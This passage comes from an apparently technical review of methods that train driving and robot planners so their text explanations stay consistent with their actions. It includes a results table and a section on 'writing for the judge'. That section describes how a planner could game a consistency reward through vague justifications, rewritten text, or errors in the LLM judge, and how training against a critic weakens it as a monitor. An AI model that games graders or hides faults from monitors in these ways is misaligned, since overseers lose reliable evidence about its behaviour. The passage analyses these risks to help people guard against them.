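| R&B-EnCoRe, Ganai and colleagues | Training text and recorded action | Text predicts the action | Real-arm success up from 63% to 80%, with no text written | An extra model and several candidate traces per example in training |
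| SEAL, *Do What You Say* | Plan and simulated outcome | Influence by design, with no test of a substituted plan | Up about 15 points on recombined tasks | Ten simulated attempts and a judge, 347 ms |
| TRUST in driving, Karnik and colleagues | Scene and text | Influence | Hard-clip collisions down from 15.33% to 10.67% | About 81% more time per decision |
| TRUST on a robot arm, Karnik and colleagues | Scene and text | Better agreement, little useful influence | Success 78.86% before, 78.26% after | A second model scores tokens, 4.4 s per decision |

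### Writing for the judge

A planner can earn a consistency reward without its text revealing any more about how it makes decisions. Suppose the text says to brake for a cyclist, but the planned path continues at 40 kilometres an hour. The planner can remove the contradiction by braking, or by keeping the path and changing the text to say there is room to pass. Both versions are consistent and mention the real cyclist, so either may pass the five checks. The penalty for path error favours braking only if the human driver braked.

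A model can also pass this check by writing vague justifications. Foutter and colleagues instructed Gemini to mark a path as consistent with its justification if the justification was vague and made no specific claim about movement. This rule is sensible for grading, since a vague sentence is hard to contradict, but as a training signal it rewards the model for writing "proceed with care" on every road, whatever the car does. They do not report how specific the justifications were, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 59.1% to 71.1% on this check came from better paths and how much from vaguer wording.

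Gemini was also used at every stage. It generated the reasoning the planners first learned from and the verdicts that trained Pinocchio, and it graded the final results. A planner that had learned to make errors Gemini misses would therefore score well. Gemini agreed with the majority of human judges on most records, which offers some reassurance. But those records came from before the planner had trained against Pinocchio, and a judge that is reliable on ordinary text may be less reliable on text optimised to score well with it.

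TRUST runs a similar risk because it pushes the policy towards words that its own model scores highly. Karnik and colleagues warn that strong steering could exploit that model's mistakes. To check for this, they had a second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, grade 100 random scenes. It graded more strictly throughout, but the share it marked correct still rose from 67.8% to 79.5%. Most of the gain therefore does not depend on the choice of judge, though two language models may share some errors.

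Training a planner against a critic also makes the critic less useful as a monitor. Before training, a low score from Pinocchio is evidence that a trace is faulty. After training, the planner has been optimized over millions of attempts to produce traces that Pinocchio scores highly, so the remaining faults are more likely to be ones Pinocchio cannot detect. Engineers who want both a reward and a monitor would need to keep a second critic out of training and have people check a sample of the traces it passes.
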